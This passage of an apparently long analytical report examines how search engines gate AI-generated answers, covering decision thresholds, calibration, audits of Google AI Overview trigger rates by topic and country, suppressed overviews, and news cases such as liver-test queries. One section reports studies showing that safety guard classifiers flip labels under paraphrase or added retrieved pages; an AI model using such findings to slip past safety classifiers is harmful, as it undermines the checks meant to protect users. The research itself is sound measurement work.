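Axelsson worried that a security officer who got mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all. A search engine has no such officer, and a false alarm deprives a user of a summary. With the values used above, each false alarm loses at most 0.8, the difference between a right answer and links, so 9,990 of them lose at most 7,992. If every dangerous query would otherwise have led to harm H, the 950 correct blocks outweigh that loss if H is above about 8.2. A classifier can therefore be worth using even if about nine in ten of its blocks are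 wrong. Anyone who collects examples of its blocks will find mostly harmless queries, even when it is working as designed.

### Checking before or after the answer exists

Whether a late check justifies its extra cost and delay depends on how much it can learn from the finished answer.

Suppose an early check estimates that an answer has a 70% chance of being right, on a topic where H is 4. The threshold is 0.84, so the system shows links, worth 0.2. Suppose a late check could separate such answers into two-thirds with a 95% chance of being right and one-third with a 20% chance. The system could show the first group, worth 0.75 each, and show links in place of the second. The average value would rise to about 0.57, so the late check would be worthwhile if generation and waiting reduced the value by less than 0.37 per query. For a query where the system would withhold the answer regardless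 of the answer's content, the late check only adds computation and delay.

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how well each kind of check works. They used three search methods to retrieve Wikipedia passages for 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, then wrote short answers. The researchers tried to predict which answers would be good from signals such as how relevant the passages seemed, how hard their text was for the model to predict, and how readable they were.

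The best predictions made before generation correlated with answer quality at 0.29 to 0.33, depending on the search method. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions ranked the answers perfectly, and 0 that they were useless. Adding the model's uncertainty about the finished answer raised the correlation to between 0.37 and 0.40, which still leaves most of the variation in quality unexplained. Used alone, that uncertainty was no better than the early signals, at 0.26 to 0.30, so a late check should keep the information that the early one collected.

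As the number of passages rose from two to ten, the early predictions got worse and the prediction based on the answer got better. If larger systems behave the same way, checking after the answer is written matters more for a summary that draws on many pages than for one that draws on two.

Relevance to the query did not reliably predict whether a passage would help the model answer. Asked who had won the most MVP awards in the NBA, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar from memory, but it got the question wrong when given a relevant passage, because the passage described the record without naming him. Tian and colleagues also tried to predict how much the passages would improve on the model's unaided answer, which was harder, with correlations of no more than 0.26. The related "Sufficient Context" experiments test whether the retrieved pages contain enough information to answer at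 all.

A check can also happen just as the model starts to write. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) trains a model on the same question with different amounts of evidence. The model learns to output the answer when the evidence is sufficient and a special abstention marker when it isn't. The method compares the probability of that marker with the probability of the answer's first word or words. The model has to read the pages but doesn't have to finish an answer that won't be shown. The model itself abstains, without a separate trigger classifier, though a gate could use the same score.

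### Questions that no answer would fit

A low-confidence answer may be wrong, but some questions should get no direct answer however confident the model is. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether one score can detect both problems, using five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. One test used 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which had a false premise. The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a detector ranks a random question of one kind above a random question of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

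The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones, so their confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.58 at telling the two apart. A simple classifier that used only the words of the question scored 0.59. Classifiers that used the models' internal activations did better, at 0.69 to 0.78. A search company that runs its own model has access to those activations, but outside auditors don't.

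A model told to check every premise also challenged 57% of the questions with sound premises. Wagner got better results by setting separate thresholds for whether a question can be answered and whether the answer is right. On a different set of questions, an 8-billion-parameter model with two thresholds could show 75% of its correct answers while staying within the study's limits for both kinds of error, compared with only 31% with one threshold. The limit for wrong answers was a loose 50%, so the comparison between the two designs is more useful than the absolute figures.

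A separate threshold for whether a question can be answered is the kind of check that might have stopped Google's answer about eating rocks.

### Calibration

The display rule compares p with a threshold, so p needs to be calibrated, meaning that the estimated probabilities match how often answers are right. Nine in ten of the answers rated at 90%, for example, should be right. Subramani and colleagues note that language models remain poorly calibrated and are often overconfident. Overconfidence can lead a product to show answers it should withhold. With an H of 4, an answer rated at 90% passes the threshold easily, but if such answers are right only 70% of the time, showing them is worth −0.5 on average, and showing links would be better.

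Calibration isn't enough on its own. If a model is right half the time, an estimator that rates every answer at 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose which answers to show. Subramani and colleagues compare this estimator with one that gives 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one. The second is less well calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.5 it shows every right answer and withholds every wrong one. With a threshold of 0.9, it would show no answers at all.

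They proposed a measure that scores an estimator by the value of the decisions it leads to, with 1 as the best possible score, and trained estimators on the models' internal activations. On multiple-choice questions, the models' raw confidence scored 0.72 on average across six models, and the best trained estimator scored 0.83. On summaries of scientific papers, which are closer to what a search engine writes, raw confidence scored 0.66 and the best trained estimator 0.78, but two simpler methods had already reached 0.77. None of the methods improved on raw confidence for high-stakes decisions about summaries, with thresholds above two-thirds, which is the range in which a careful gate for medical questions would operate.

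### Why reworded queries get different results

Any threshold will treat some queries that mean the same thing differently. A system might rate the answer to one wording at 0.85 and the answer to another at 0.83. With a threshold of 0.84, the first user sees an answer and the second sees links. Under the display rule, this choice makes little difference, because the answers are worth 0.25 and 0.15 and links are worth 0.20. But it still looks arbitrary to someone who compares the two pages.

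Larger swings in score are more worrying. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studied six open guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. In one example, a guard model gave the polite refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41 and labelled it unsafe. The lower score may reflect the word "unsafe" rather than the meaning of the sentence.

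The researchers then generated paraphrases of many responses and counted how often at least one of them changed the label.

| Original score | Responses with at least one changed label |
|---|---|
| Confidently safe (0.75 or above) | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently unsafe (0.25 or below) | 36% to 75% |

The ambiguous group changed often, as expected near a boundary. The third group's changes are more surprising because its scores started far from the boundary. Some of its percentages are round numbers such as 50 and 75, which suggests it contained few responses. Trying more paraphrases also raises the count, so these figures overstate the chance that any single rewording changes the result. The study tested guards on finished responses, so rates for search queries could be quite different.

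Pinneri and Louizos trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. Scores varied about 58% less, and calibration improved by up to 40%. The gains only partly carried over to unfamiliar styles such as legal language and pirate talk. On these styles, two of the larger guards changed more of their confidently safe labels after training than before.

Retrieved pages can also change a gate's decision. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) defines a robust guard as one whose label for a query stays the same when someone adds harmless retrieved documents. A gate that reads the query and the pages together could fail that test whenever the search index changes, even if the query stays the same.

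### Unknown harms and changing queries

Nobody knows H for most queries. Franc and colleagues point out that it is hard to set penalties for mistakes and rejections when they are measured in different units, such as a wrong dose and a lost minute. Geifman and El-Yaniv raised the same problem for the decision to disengage a car's autopilot. H also varies between people who type the same words, since a pharmacist would notice a wrong dose that a worried parent might follow. B and V are easier to study because field experiments can estimate what users gain from summaries.

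A wrong overview can publicly embarrass the company, while withholding one mostly hurts the user, who may not know that anything was missing. If a company bases H on how embarrassed it would be, it may be too cautious about topics that attract journalists and not cautious enough about mistakes that nobody notices.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's statistical guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the labeled sample, but search queries change with the news, the season and the product itself. Wagner found that classifiers that read the models' activations scored 0.97 to 0.99 at separating answerable from unanswerable questions on the benchmark used to train them, but only 0.65 to 0.70 on the Reddit questions. Much of the success on the benchmark came from the wording of the questions, which was enough on its own to score 0.87.

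A change in the mix of queries affects the results even if the classifier works as well as before. In the example with one million queries, suppose a news event raises the dangerous share from 0.1% to 1%. Nearly half of the blocks would then be correct, which looks like an improvement, but the classifier would miss 500 dangerous queries instead of 50.

### Missing labels for withheld answers

A product gets no user reactions to the overviews it withholds, which is an example of what researchers call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates it with a lender that wanted to test an automated system on the lender's past decisions. If the system would have rejected a loan that an officer approved, the lender could check whether the borrower had repaid. But it had no repayment record to check for loans that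 the officer rejected and the system would have approved. Medicine has a similar problem, known as verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, a test's measured accuracy can be misleading if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they select for further testing.

A looser gate is harder for a search company to evaluate than a stricter one, because it would show answers that the current gate withholds. Suppose the current gate shows answers on 20% of queries and 5% of those answers are wrong. A looser gate would show the same answers and extend coverage to 25% of queries. Without any information about the additional answers, the company knows only that the new error rate would be between 4% and 24%.

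A search company can generate the answers it withheld and pay people to grade them, whereas a lender can't observe whether a loan it never made would have been repaid. The company can also run a new gate on old queries, which D'Amour notes is impossible with human decisions. Grading would show whether the answers were right, but not whether users would have found them helpful or acted on the wrong ones.

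To learn that, the company would have to use exploration, showing a small random group of users some of the answers it would otherwise withhold. This is an ordinary product test for questions about stains or quarterbacks, but for questions about overdoses it would expose people to the harm the gate exists to prevent, so evidence will probably remain scarcest where H is highest.

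## Audits of when search engines show AI answers

Outsiders usually see only the answers a search engine displays, but they can send it thousands of queries and record which ones return an AI-generated answer. These audits show how the trigger rate varies with the wording, topic, country and date of a search. They seldom show whether a missing answer was a mistake, because there is normally no text to grade.

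Published trigger rates for Google's AI Overviews range from 13.7% to 97%. Much of that variation comes from researchers' choice of queries.

### How the choice of queries changes the rate

The lowest figure comes from trending searches. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected the queries that Google Trends listed as popular in the United States each day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They ran the queries from a data center in Northern Virginia, using a fresh browser profile each time so that earlier searches couldn't affect the results. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) returned an overview. Some queries trended for several days and were counted more than once, and giving each distinct query equal weight raised the rate to 16.0%. Just over half of the searches were about sports, and the sample leaves out most everyday questions because they don't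 trend.

Overviews appeared on 64.7% of questions, defined as queries beginning with one of 15 words such as "how", "who" or "is", but on only 9.5% of other queries. Among questions, the rate was 84.3% for "how" and 73.4% for "why", but 47.9% for "who" and 39.8% for "did". Longer queries also triggered overviews more often, even without a question word. The rate was 3.4% for two-word queries, which are often just a name, and 38.7% for queries of six or more words that had no question word. These results fit Google's advice to advertisers that overviews generally trigger on complex questions. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found the same pattern in searches that real users made in March 2025, so it isn't limited to trending queries or automated browsers.

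A much larger count comes from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. In *What Triggers AI Overviews?*, Law analyzed 146 million of the company's stored results pages from September 2025 and found overviews on 20.5% of them. The rate was 57.9% for questions and 15.5% for other searches. The sample is large enough to make random error negligible, but Ahrefs chooses keywords that matter to its customers, and its own software assigned the topic labels.

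Audits that start from collections of questions find much higher rates. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) drew 11,372 English queries from nine existing datasets, and about two-thirds of them were questions. In the United States, 67% of the queries returned an overview in 2025. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy and found an overview on 84% of the results pages. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 500 queries from MS MARCO, a dataset of real Bing searches. Typical examples are "what causes inflamed pancreas" and "where is the amur leopard found". Google gave AI answers to 97.0% of these queries in English, the highest rate of the three audits.

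Shir Weinbrand, a PhD student at Queensland University of Technology, examined more than 17,000 Australian Google results pages for political and news searches and found an AI overview on nearly half of them, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026).

| Audit | Queries | Place and date | Pages with a visible overview |
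|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | United States, March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Law | Marketing keywords | Desktop searches, September 2025 | 20.5% |
| ADM+S Centre | Politics and news | Australia, April–June 2025 | Nearly half |
| Aral and colleagues | Research datasets, mostly questions | United States, August–September 2025 | 67% |
| Hu and colleagues | Baby-care and pregnancy questions | New York, April 2025 | 84% |
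| Li and colleagues | Bing queries, in English | Milan, June–July 2026 | 97.0% |

A short calculation shows how much the mix of queries matters. The overall rate is an average of the rates for questions and for other queries, weighted by how common each is. Questions made up 4,198 of the 55,393 trending searches, or 7.6%, so the total is:

0.076 × 64.7% + 0.924 × 9.5% = 4.9% + 8.8% = 13.7%

If half of the searches had been questions, the same two rates would have produced a very different total:

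0.5 × 64.7% + 0.5 × 9.5% = 37.1%

Both calculations assume that Google behaves the same way. If two-thirds of the searches were questions, as in the audit by Aral and colleagues, the total would be about 46%. Their American figure was 67%, so the difference in the share of questions could account for roughly 32 of the 53 percentage points between the two audits.

The same adjustment explains little of the gap between trending searches and the Ahrefs keywords. With a question share of 7.6%, the Ahrefs rate would still be 18.7%. Most of the gap comes from queries that aren't questions, which trigger AI answers more often in Ahrefs' database of marketing keywords than among trending searches, many of which are for athletes and teams.

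The share of questions also cannot explain a rate of 97%, since a sample made up entirely of trending questions would reach only 64.7%. The Bing queries were mostly requests for settled facts, with 325 of the 500 classed as general knowledge, whereas trending questions are more often about that day's events. Li and colleagues also searched from Italy while logged in to a Google account.

Google may also have changed between the audits. The trending audit ended in April 2026, and the searches from Milan began in late June. *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy* (Silva, 2026) reported that, in between, Google announced what it called its biggest overhaul of Search in more than 25 years. Some queries would now take users into an interactive AI interface instead of the familiar list of links, according to *Google announces changes to Search* (Pew Research Center, 2026). None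 of these audits ran the same queries before and after the overhaul, so it is unknown how much of the difference the overhaul caused.

Comparisons within one audit are therefore safer than comparisons between audits. Even within an audit, though, people can phrase their searches differently depending on the topic.

### Politics and news

In the trending audit, overviews appeared for 7.5% of politics queries and 9.6% of law and government queries. Xu and colleagues interpreted the low rates as a sign of editorial discretion that Google hasn't disclosed in detail. Google did say in 2025 that overviews shouldn't appear for highly sensitive topics, so some restriction on politics wouldn't be surprising.

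But the rates alone are weak evidence of a special rule for politics. Overviews were about as rare for climate (7.4%), which includes many weather forecasts, and rarer for beauty and fashion (3.5%), where political caution can't be the reason. Many trending politics queries are probably politicians' names. Across all topics, queries that weren't questions had a rate of 9.5%, so a category consisting almost entirely of names could have a rate near 7.5% without a special rule. To test for a rule, researchers would need to compare political and non-political queries of the same form and length, but the published tables show topic and wording only separately.

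The Ahrefs data show a similar drop for news queries. Overviews appeared on 6.3% of queries that the company's software labeled "very newsy", 17.8% of the "somewhat newsy" and 20.7% of the rest. The "very newsy" group had more than 300,000 queries, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. It could come from a rule about news, from a lack of settled sources in the first hours of a story, or from the short phrases that people type when they want headlines.

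The Australian results are harder to reconcile with Google's stated aim, a year earlier, of not showing overviews for hard news. Nearly half of the political and news searches in Weinbrand's sample returned one. But the sample also covered long-running policy issues, elections and politicians, and a question about how a housing policy works isn't hard news, so the overall figure doesn't show how often Google answered queries about the day's events.

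Within the sample, searches about political issues tended to produce longer, more structured overviews, while searches for news on politics or the political process often produced leaner ones. Google may therefore be varying the amount of generated text by topic as well as deciding whether to show any. The ADM+S Centre reported that some searches returned only the notice "An AI Overview is not available for this search", most often when the query concerned a political figure or a sensitive political topic. A pattern in these notices is better evidence of a special restriction than a low rate of overviews, because Google may show an ordinary page of links for many reasons.

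Overviews do appear during live events. On April 2, 2026, the day of the Artemis II launch, 32.1% of trending searches showed an Overview, more than twice the average for the period. On March 16, after the Oscars and the announcement of the college basketball tournament teams, the figure was 22.3%. People may have asked more questions on those days, such as where to watch the launch, but a strict rule against current events would still have kept the rate down.

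Google's 2025 documents don't show whether the company relaxed its news rule or just stopped describing it. These audits can't answer that question, because no one ran a fixed set of fresh news queries before and after the wording changed. Such a test would be hard to design because a query about a breaking story stops being a news query within days. A researcher would have to match new stories with old ones rather than repeat the same queries.

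### Health and other sensitive subjects

Health queries get overviews more often than average, even though Google applies stricter standards to the pages that support them. In the trending audit, 26.6% of health queries got overviews, nearly double the overall rate, though that figure comes from only 278 queries. The much larger Ahrefs dataset shows the same tendency, with overviews on 44.1% of medical queries. Health questions from research datasets trigger overviews even more often. Google evidently doesn't avoid health topics, which is consistent with its written policy.

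Google may still treat some health topics differently from others. In *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, Zha and Chang (2026) ran the ten most-searched queries for each of 12 health topics in May 2026 on Google in 11 countries and on Baidu in China. Google returned an overview for roughly 90% of queries about common conditions such as diabetes, but only about 42% of those about traditional Chinese medicine (herbal medicine, acupuncture and cupping).

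Zha and Chang suggest that Google is more cautious where the medical evidence is disputed. Differences in what people want could also contribute. Someone who searches for acupuncture may be looking for a clinic, and overviews appear on only 7.9% of local searches in the Ahrefs data. Each category has only 30 distinct queries, so a few requests for nearby practitioners would lower the rate noticeably.

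Subjects that Google might consider dangerous or explicit have much lower rates.

| Ahrefs category | Queries with an overview |
|---|---|
| All keywords | 20.5% |
| Drugs | 12.6% |
| Scams | 11.3% |
| Self-harm | 7.7% |
| Violence | 7.7% |
| Weapons | 5.3% |
| Adult content | 1.5% |
| Gambling | 1.4% |

If the labels are right, Google withholds overviews far more consistently on gambling than on self-harm, which would be odd if its only aim were to prevent injury. But automatic labeling can put a song title or an academic question about prevention in the self-harm group, and some of the 2,537 overviews in that group may have pointed people toward help. Law counted the overviews but didn't assess their content. The figures suggest that Google limits overviews on these subjects without banning them, but they can't show how many of the exceptions were mistakes.

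A sensible trigger classifier would show fewer overviews where they are less reliable. Xu and colleagues looked for such a link by checking the overviews against their sources. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the overview's cited pages. It found no support for 11.0% of the claims, either because the pages didn't mention them or because at least one page contradicted them. Some of these may have had support in social media posts, which the researchers didn't collect. Even if such posts supported every claim that could have come from them, about 5% of claims would still lack support.

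Across topics, the correlation between the trigger rate and the share of supported claims was only 0.313 and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.192). The researchers concluded that the two are largely independent and that topics with few overviews aren't necessarily safer. But with just 19 categories, the standard formula gives a plausible range of about −0.16 to 0.67 for the true correlation, so the data are compatible with no link or a fairly strong one.

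Several of the 19 data points are also unreliable. Beauty and fashion had only five overviews, and pets and animals had six. Climate had the lowest share of supported claims, at 48%, largely because weather pages had updated their numbers by the time the researchers downloaded them. Since climate also had a low trigger rate, this error probably made the correlation look stronger than it was.

Even a precise correlation would describe only the overviews that Google showed. A topic might have few errors because Google filters out bad answers well or because the questions are easy. Either could explain why health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%.

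### The change in Covid queries

Aral and colleagues found that the share of Covid queries with an AI Overview rose from 1% in October and November 2024 to 66% in August and September 2025, the largest change in any of the audits. They ran the same queries in both periods, so the growth can't come from people typing longer or more complex searches. Both rounds covered the seven countries that had AI Overviews during the first: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and Indonesia.

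The full study covers 243 countries, but this comparison uses only seven. The Covid group contains 74 queries, all mentioning "Covid" or "coronavirus". In the 2024 results, 1% is about five overviews in 518 searches. The sample is small, but a 65-point jump is too large to be chance.

The researchers attribute the change to US politics. They say Google restricted Overviews on Covid in 2024 because the Biden administration was pressing platforms to limit Covid misinformation. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order that condemned and ended this policy. Overviews on Covid then increased "almost overnight".

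The general growth of AI overviews can't by itself explain the jump for Covid queries. Overviews became more common on every topic, but the average increase in the seven countries was 67%, which would have raised the Covid rate only from 1% to about 2%. The rate also more than tripled for shopping queries and more than quadrupled for searches for a particular website, with no change in government policy to explain either increase.

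Better technology doesn't explain the increase well either, because Google's system was already answering 51% of other health queries in 2024, and many Covid questions, such as how long symptoms last, are no harder than those. The 1% rate for Covid looks like the result of a rule that blocked the subject. By the later audit, the rate for health queries had risen to about 72%, close to the new rate for Covid, which would fit the removal of such a rule.

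Google could have removed a Covid rule for several reasons. Its executives may have responded to the new administration, or its engineers may have decided that newer models could handle the subject. By 2025 medical advice was also changing more slowly than it had during the emergency, so a rule written for a fast-moving topic may no longer have been needed. These reasons could have combined, since a company growing more confident in its product might also see less political risk in using it.

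The timing can't distinguish between them, because more than nine months passed between the end of the first round of searches and the start of the second. The change could have come in December 2024, before the order, or in August 2025, long after it. The data don't show that it happened almost overnight.

A clearer problem with the legal argument is the paper's claim that the Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* "largely upheld the President's right to set such policy". The Court decided the case in June 2024 on standing, which is whether the people suing have a sufficient stake in the dispute. It ruled that two states and five individuals hadn't shown a strong enough connection between the government's contacts with social media companies and the harm they feared. It didn't rule on whether those contacts were lawful. The case also concerned the removal of users' posts, not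 a search engine's own summaries. Trump's order was directed at federal officials and required nothing of Google.

None of this rules out political influence, which can work without a court ruling or legal order. Better evidence would include the date of the change, internal documents, or a comparison with other health topics that had become politically sensitive. Results for each country would help less than they might seem to, because an American company could apply a decision made for political reasons at home to every market.

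In 2025, overviews on Covid displayed references only 50% of the time, compared with 92% for overviews on other subjects. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Google may have been using a different format for Covid, or the commercial service that collected the results may have missed some of the links. If the difference is real, users got less help checking the answers on a subject that Google had recently treated as too sensitive to answer.

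### Countries and languages

By late 2025, overviews were available in 229 of the 243 countries and territories in the study. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba were among those without them, though France has since gained them. In most places that had the feature, between 55% and 70% of the queries returned an overview, but the rate was only 7.4% in Iceland and 8.3% in Somalia.

Lack of internet access can't explain the low rate in Iceland, because almost everyone there is online. Google may have been introducing the feature gradually. All the queries were in English, so rates for searches in Icelandic could be quite different. The researchers also simulated each location through a setting in the commercial search service instead of using computers in those countries, and the simulation may work better for some places than for others.

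In a statistical model of the 2025 results, country was a better predictor of whether an overview appeared than the query's form or topic. Part of this effect is almost automatic, since a country without the feature, such as Cuba, has a rate of zero whatever people ask. Still, the result shows how much the eligibility stage of a gate can matter.

Li and colleagues ran each of their 500 queries in English and in a Chinese translation. Baidu, China's largest search engine, returned a generated answer for 82.0% of the Chinese versions but only 4.0% of the English ones. Google's rates were almost equal, at 97.6% in Chinese and 97.0% in English.

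The two versions of each query had the same meaning, so the subject matter can't explain Baidu's gap. The cause could be a language rule, weak coverage of English pages, or both. The researchers ran the searches from Milan, where Baidu might work differently than it does in China. They also used machine translation, although a native speaker checked 100 of the translations and found them all acceptable.

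Baidu's rates by topic suggest that its priorities differ from Google's. Of the queries in Chinese, Baidu answered 97.7% of those about health, its highest rate for any topic, and 70.6% of those about shopping, its lowest. Zha and Chang found that Baidu answered queries about traditional Chinese medicine more often than Google did. Its rate was lowest for subjects where the law varies between countries, such as abortion and gender-affirming care. These samples are small, but they indicate that search companies disagree about which medical questions need caution.

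### Suppressed overviews

Hu and colleagues saved the code of every Google results page in their study of baby-care and pregnancy questions. In 157 cases, the code contained an AI overview that the page didn't display. Some of these pages carried the notice that no overview was available, and others had no sign of an overview.

The counts reveal more about the gate than the 84% figure does:

| What the page contained | Pages | Share of 1,508 |
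|---|---|---|
| A visible overview | 1,272 | 84.4% |
| A suppressed overview | 157 | 10.4% |
| No overview text | 79 | 5.2% |

Google's system thus had overview text ready for about 95% of the questions but hid it for 11% of those. It hid a finished overview twice as often as it had none to send.

The hidden overviews were worse on average by two measures. About 16% had low relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. When the page also had a featured snippet, 31% of the hidden overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. A snippet can be wrong, so an overview that is inconsistent with it isn't necessarily wrong.

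A check that ran after generation and hid answers that missed the question or conflicted with other evidence would produce this pattern. The percentages work out to about 35 low-relevance answers, of which about 25 were hidden and 10 were shown. But about 132 of the hidden answers weren't of low relevance, so relevance can't be the main reason for most of the hiding.

The hidden texts often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content, which suggests another reason they were hidden. Google may check for such claims after generating an answer, or it may have a rule about abortion and vaccines that depends only on the query.

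A rule based on the query could leave hidden text in the page's code if the system runs the classifier and the language model at the same time to reduce the user's wait. The model might finish writing before the classifier's decision takes effect, and the page would then hide an answer whose text had not been checked. An answer stored from an earlier search could also remain in the code after a new rule blocked the query. The hidden answers might be less relevant because disputed questions are harder to answer well.

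Random experiments are a less likely cause. If Google were hiding overviews from a random group of users to measure their effect, the hidden answers should be about as good as the visible ones. It is also somewhat uncertain whether Google suppressed the overviews at all, because the researchers inferred this from missing page elements and styling, and Google hasn't confirmed it.

The evidence establishes that Google sometimes has an answer and doesn't show it. A check on the finished text is a plausible reason, but the evidence doesn't prove that Google runs one. Running each of these queries many times would help test this, because the wording of an overview changes from one search to the next. If Google hid only the poor versions of an answer, the text would have to be affecting the decision, while a rule about the query would be the simpler explanation if Google hid every version.

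### Repeated and reworded queries

Many of the trending queries trended on more than one day, so Xu and colleagues could compare 17,867 pairs of searches for the same query on different dates. In 95.9% of the pairs, Google made the same decision both times about whether to show an AI answer. This is the nearest substitute for data on how often the decision changes when someone runs the same query several times in quick succession, which none of these audits reports.

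Most trending queries never get an overview, so many pairs would match by chance. If Google had chosen at random at the overall rate of 13.7%, about 76% of pairs would have matched. The observed agreement of 96% is well above that, so the decision depends heavily on something that stays the same from day to day. The other 4% of pairs could differ because of chance, a change at Google, or developments in the story behind the query.

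The text of the overviews was much less stable than the decision to show one. When both searches returned an overview, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of the pairs. If the decision depended heavily on small details of the finished text, it would probably have changed more often. A check on the finished text could still produce stable decisions if it tested broader qualities that survive a change of wording, such as whether the answer addressed the question.

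Zha and Chang repeated their health queries several times during May 2026. They reported that the responses were often identical and otherwise differed only slightly, but gave no figures for how often an overview appeared or disappeared. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of location in September 2024 by running 528 queries from five simulated American cities. The trigger rate was between 90.7% and 92.6% in every city. These similar rates make a large effect of location within the country unlikely, although the queries that triggered overviews may have differed between cities.

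The baby-care study also tested small changes in wording by asking 157 questions in neutral, positive and negative versions, such as whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them, and whether it is unsafe. Overviews appeared for 86.0% of the neutral versions, 86.6% of the negative ones and 76.4% of the positive ones. For 39 of the 157 questions, at least one version had no visible overview. A parent who asks whether something is safe may therefore be a little less likely to get a generated answer than one who asks whether it is unsafe.

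Some of those differences may have nothing to do with the wording. The study doesn't report how often the decision would have changed if the researchers had sent exactly the same question three times.

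## Reported cases of inconsistent blocking

News reports about blocked AI answers usually rest on a handful of searches, too few to establish a trigger rate. Unlike many large audits, they include the company's explanation and sometimes a second test after the company made a change. The best-documented cases concern liver tests, a president's health and elections.

### Liver tests and patching by query

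The British Liver Trust (2026), a charity, says that in early 2025 people who searched Google for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" were getting misleading information. A report on AI search results and health, with input from 70 organizations, followed in May.

In January 2026, a Guardian investigation found that Google's AI overview for a question about liver tests gave many numbers with little context and made no allowance for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with serious liver disease could conclude that a test result was normal and skip a follow-up appointment. After the investigation, Google removed the overviews for that question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". The Guardian's report, republished in the Irish Examiner as *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, said that two shorter searches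 still returned an overview: "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test). Google said it was reviewing the new examples.

The gap seems to have closed quickly. TechCrunch tried several of the queries hours after the Guardian published and got no overviews, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls AI summaries for liver test queries amid accuracy concerns*. Google still offered to answer the same question in AI Mode, and in some cases the top search result was the Guardian's article. Two days later, the two original questions returned short excerpts from ordinary web pages, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

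The first results look like patching by query, in which a company blocks the wording that someone complained about and leaves similar wordings alone. This is quick and removes few useful answers. But people can ask about the same blood test in hundreds of ways. Suppose 1,000 people look for the normal range, and 200 of them use one of the two blocked questions. If about five people use each of the other wordings, blocking ten more protects only another 50. Blocking every request for a laboratory reference range would protect nearly everyone, but it would also withhold sound answers about tests that are easier to interpret.

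The case doesn't prove that Google used a list of exact queries. The two blocked questions differ by one word, while the searches that still showed AI-generated answers use an abbreviation and have no question word. A classifier based on similarity could have blocked the first pair and missed the second. The later disappearance of those answers also has several possible causes. Google may have added the Guardian's new examples to a list, or a broader change may have taken a few hours to reach all users. The news coverage may also have affected whether an AI-generated answer appeared, since a search that had returned medical pages was now returning a news story.

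Testing wordings that no journalist had published would help distinguish between these explanations. If Google had patched only the reported queries, a search for the normal level of a particular liver enzyme would still have produced an overview. None of the outlets reported such a test. The British Liver Trust welcomed the change but warned that a differently worded question might still produce a misleading overview.

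The standard Google applied is also unclear. Google told The Independent (*Google removes multiple AI health summaries*) that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". Google may be right about the individual numbers, but the charity complained largely that the overview didn't warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. A check that compares each sentence with its source could pass every number and still miss that omission.

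Google left up other overviews that the Guardian had flagged, on cancer and mental health, although experts had called them "completely wrong" and "really dangerous". Google defended these overviews, saying they linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. The liver overviews may have failed some test that these passed, but Google does not comment on individual removals, so outsiders can't tell.

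Removing the summary achieved less because Google still offered AI Mode, which let users get a generated answer to the same question with one more click. AI Mode's separate threshold makes sense if people who ask for an AI answer are more likely to treat it with care. But there is no evidence in the reports that these users learned that Google had just withdrawn a summary on the subject.

### Searches about Trump and dementia

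On September 30, 2025, The Verge searched Google for "does trump show signs of dementia" and got the notice "An AI Overview is not available for this search". AI Mode returned ten links and no summary, and did the same when the question mentioned Alzheimer's or senility, according to TechBriefly's *Google AI search blocks Trump dementia query summaries* (2025).

Other outlets compared Trump with Joe Biden, and their results for AI Overviews didn't match. Lubin, in *Google AI Overview appears to block results on searches*, got the notice for "is trump in cognitive decline" and a summary for the same question about Biden. When she tried The Verge's original wording, the notice no longer appeared. Newsweek also found overviews available for former presidents, according to AlterNet's *Google appears to block searches about Trump’s mental health*. But in *Google potentially hiding AI Overview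 searches about Trump’s mental state*, MobileSyrup reported getting no overview for any question about either man, while a question about Justin Trudeau and Katy Perry did produce one. Accounts of The Verge's tests also differ. TechBriefly described the results for other presidents as "mixed or full", whereas Gülen (2025), in *Google AI blocks Trump dementia query summaries*, reported simply that Google allowed summaries for Biden and Obama.

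The results for AI Mode were more consistent. Lubin and MobileSyrup both got links for Trump and a summary for Biden. The Daily Beast's *Google Accused of Blocking Searches About Trump, 79, and Dementia* includes a side-by-side image of different results for the two men.

Google replied that its systems automatically determine where an AI response will be useful and that "it's not always 100 percent consistent". It added that AI Mode may show links for some topics, "like current events". Google had removed its caution about current events from its main public document that May. The reply suggests that AI Mode still had some rule about current events and that Google had only stopped publishing it there.

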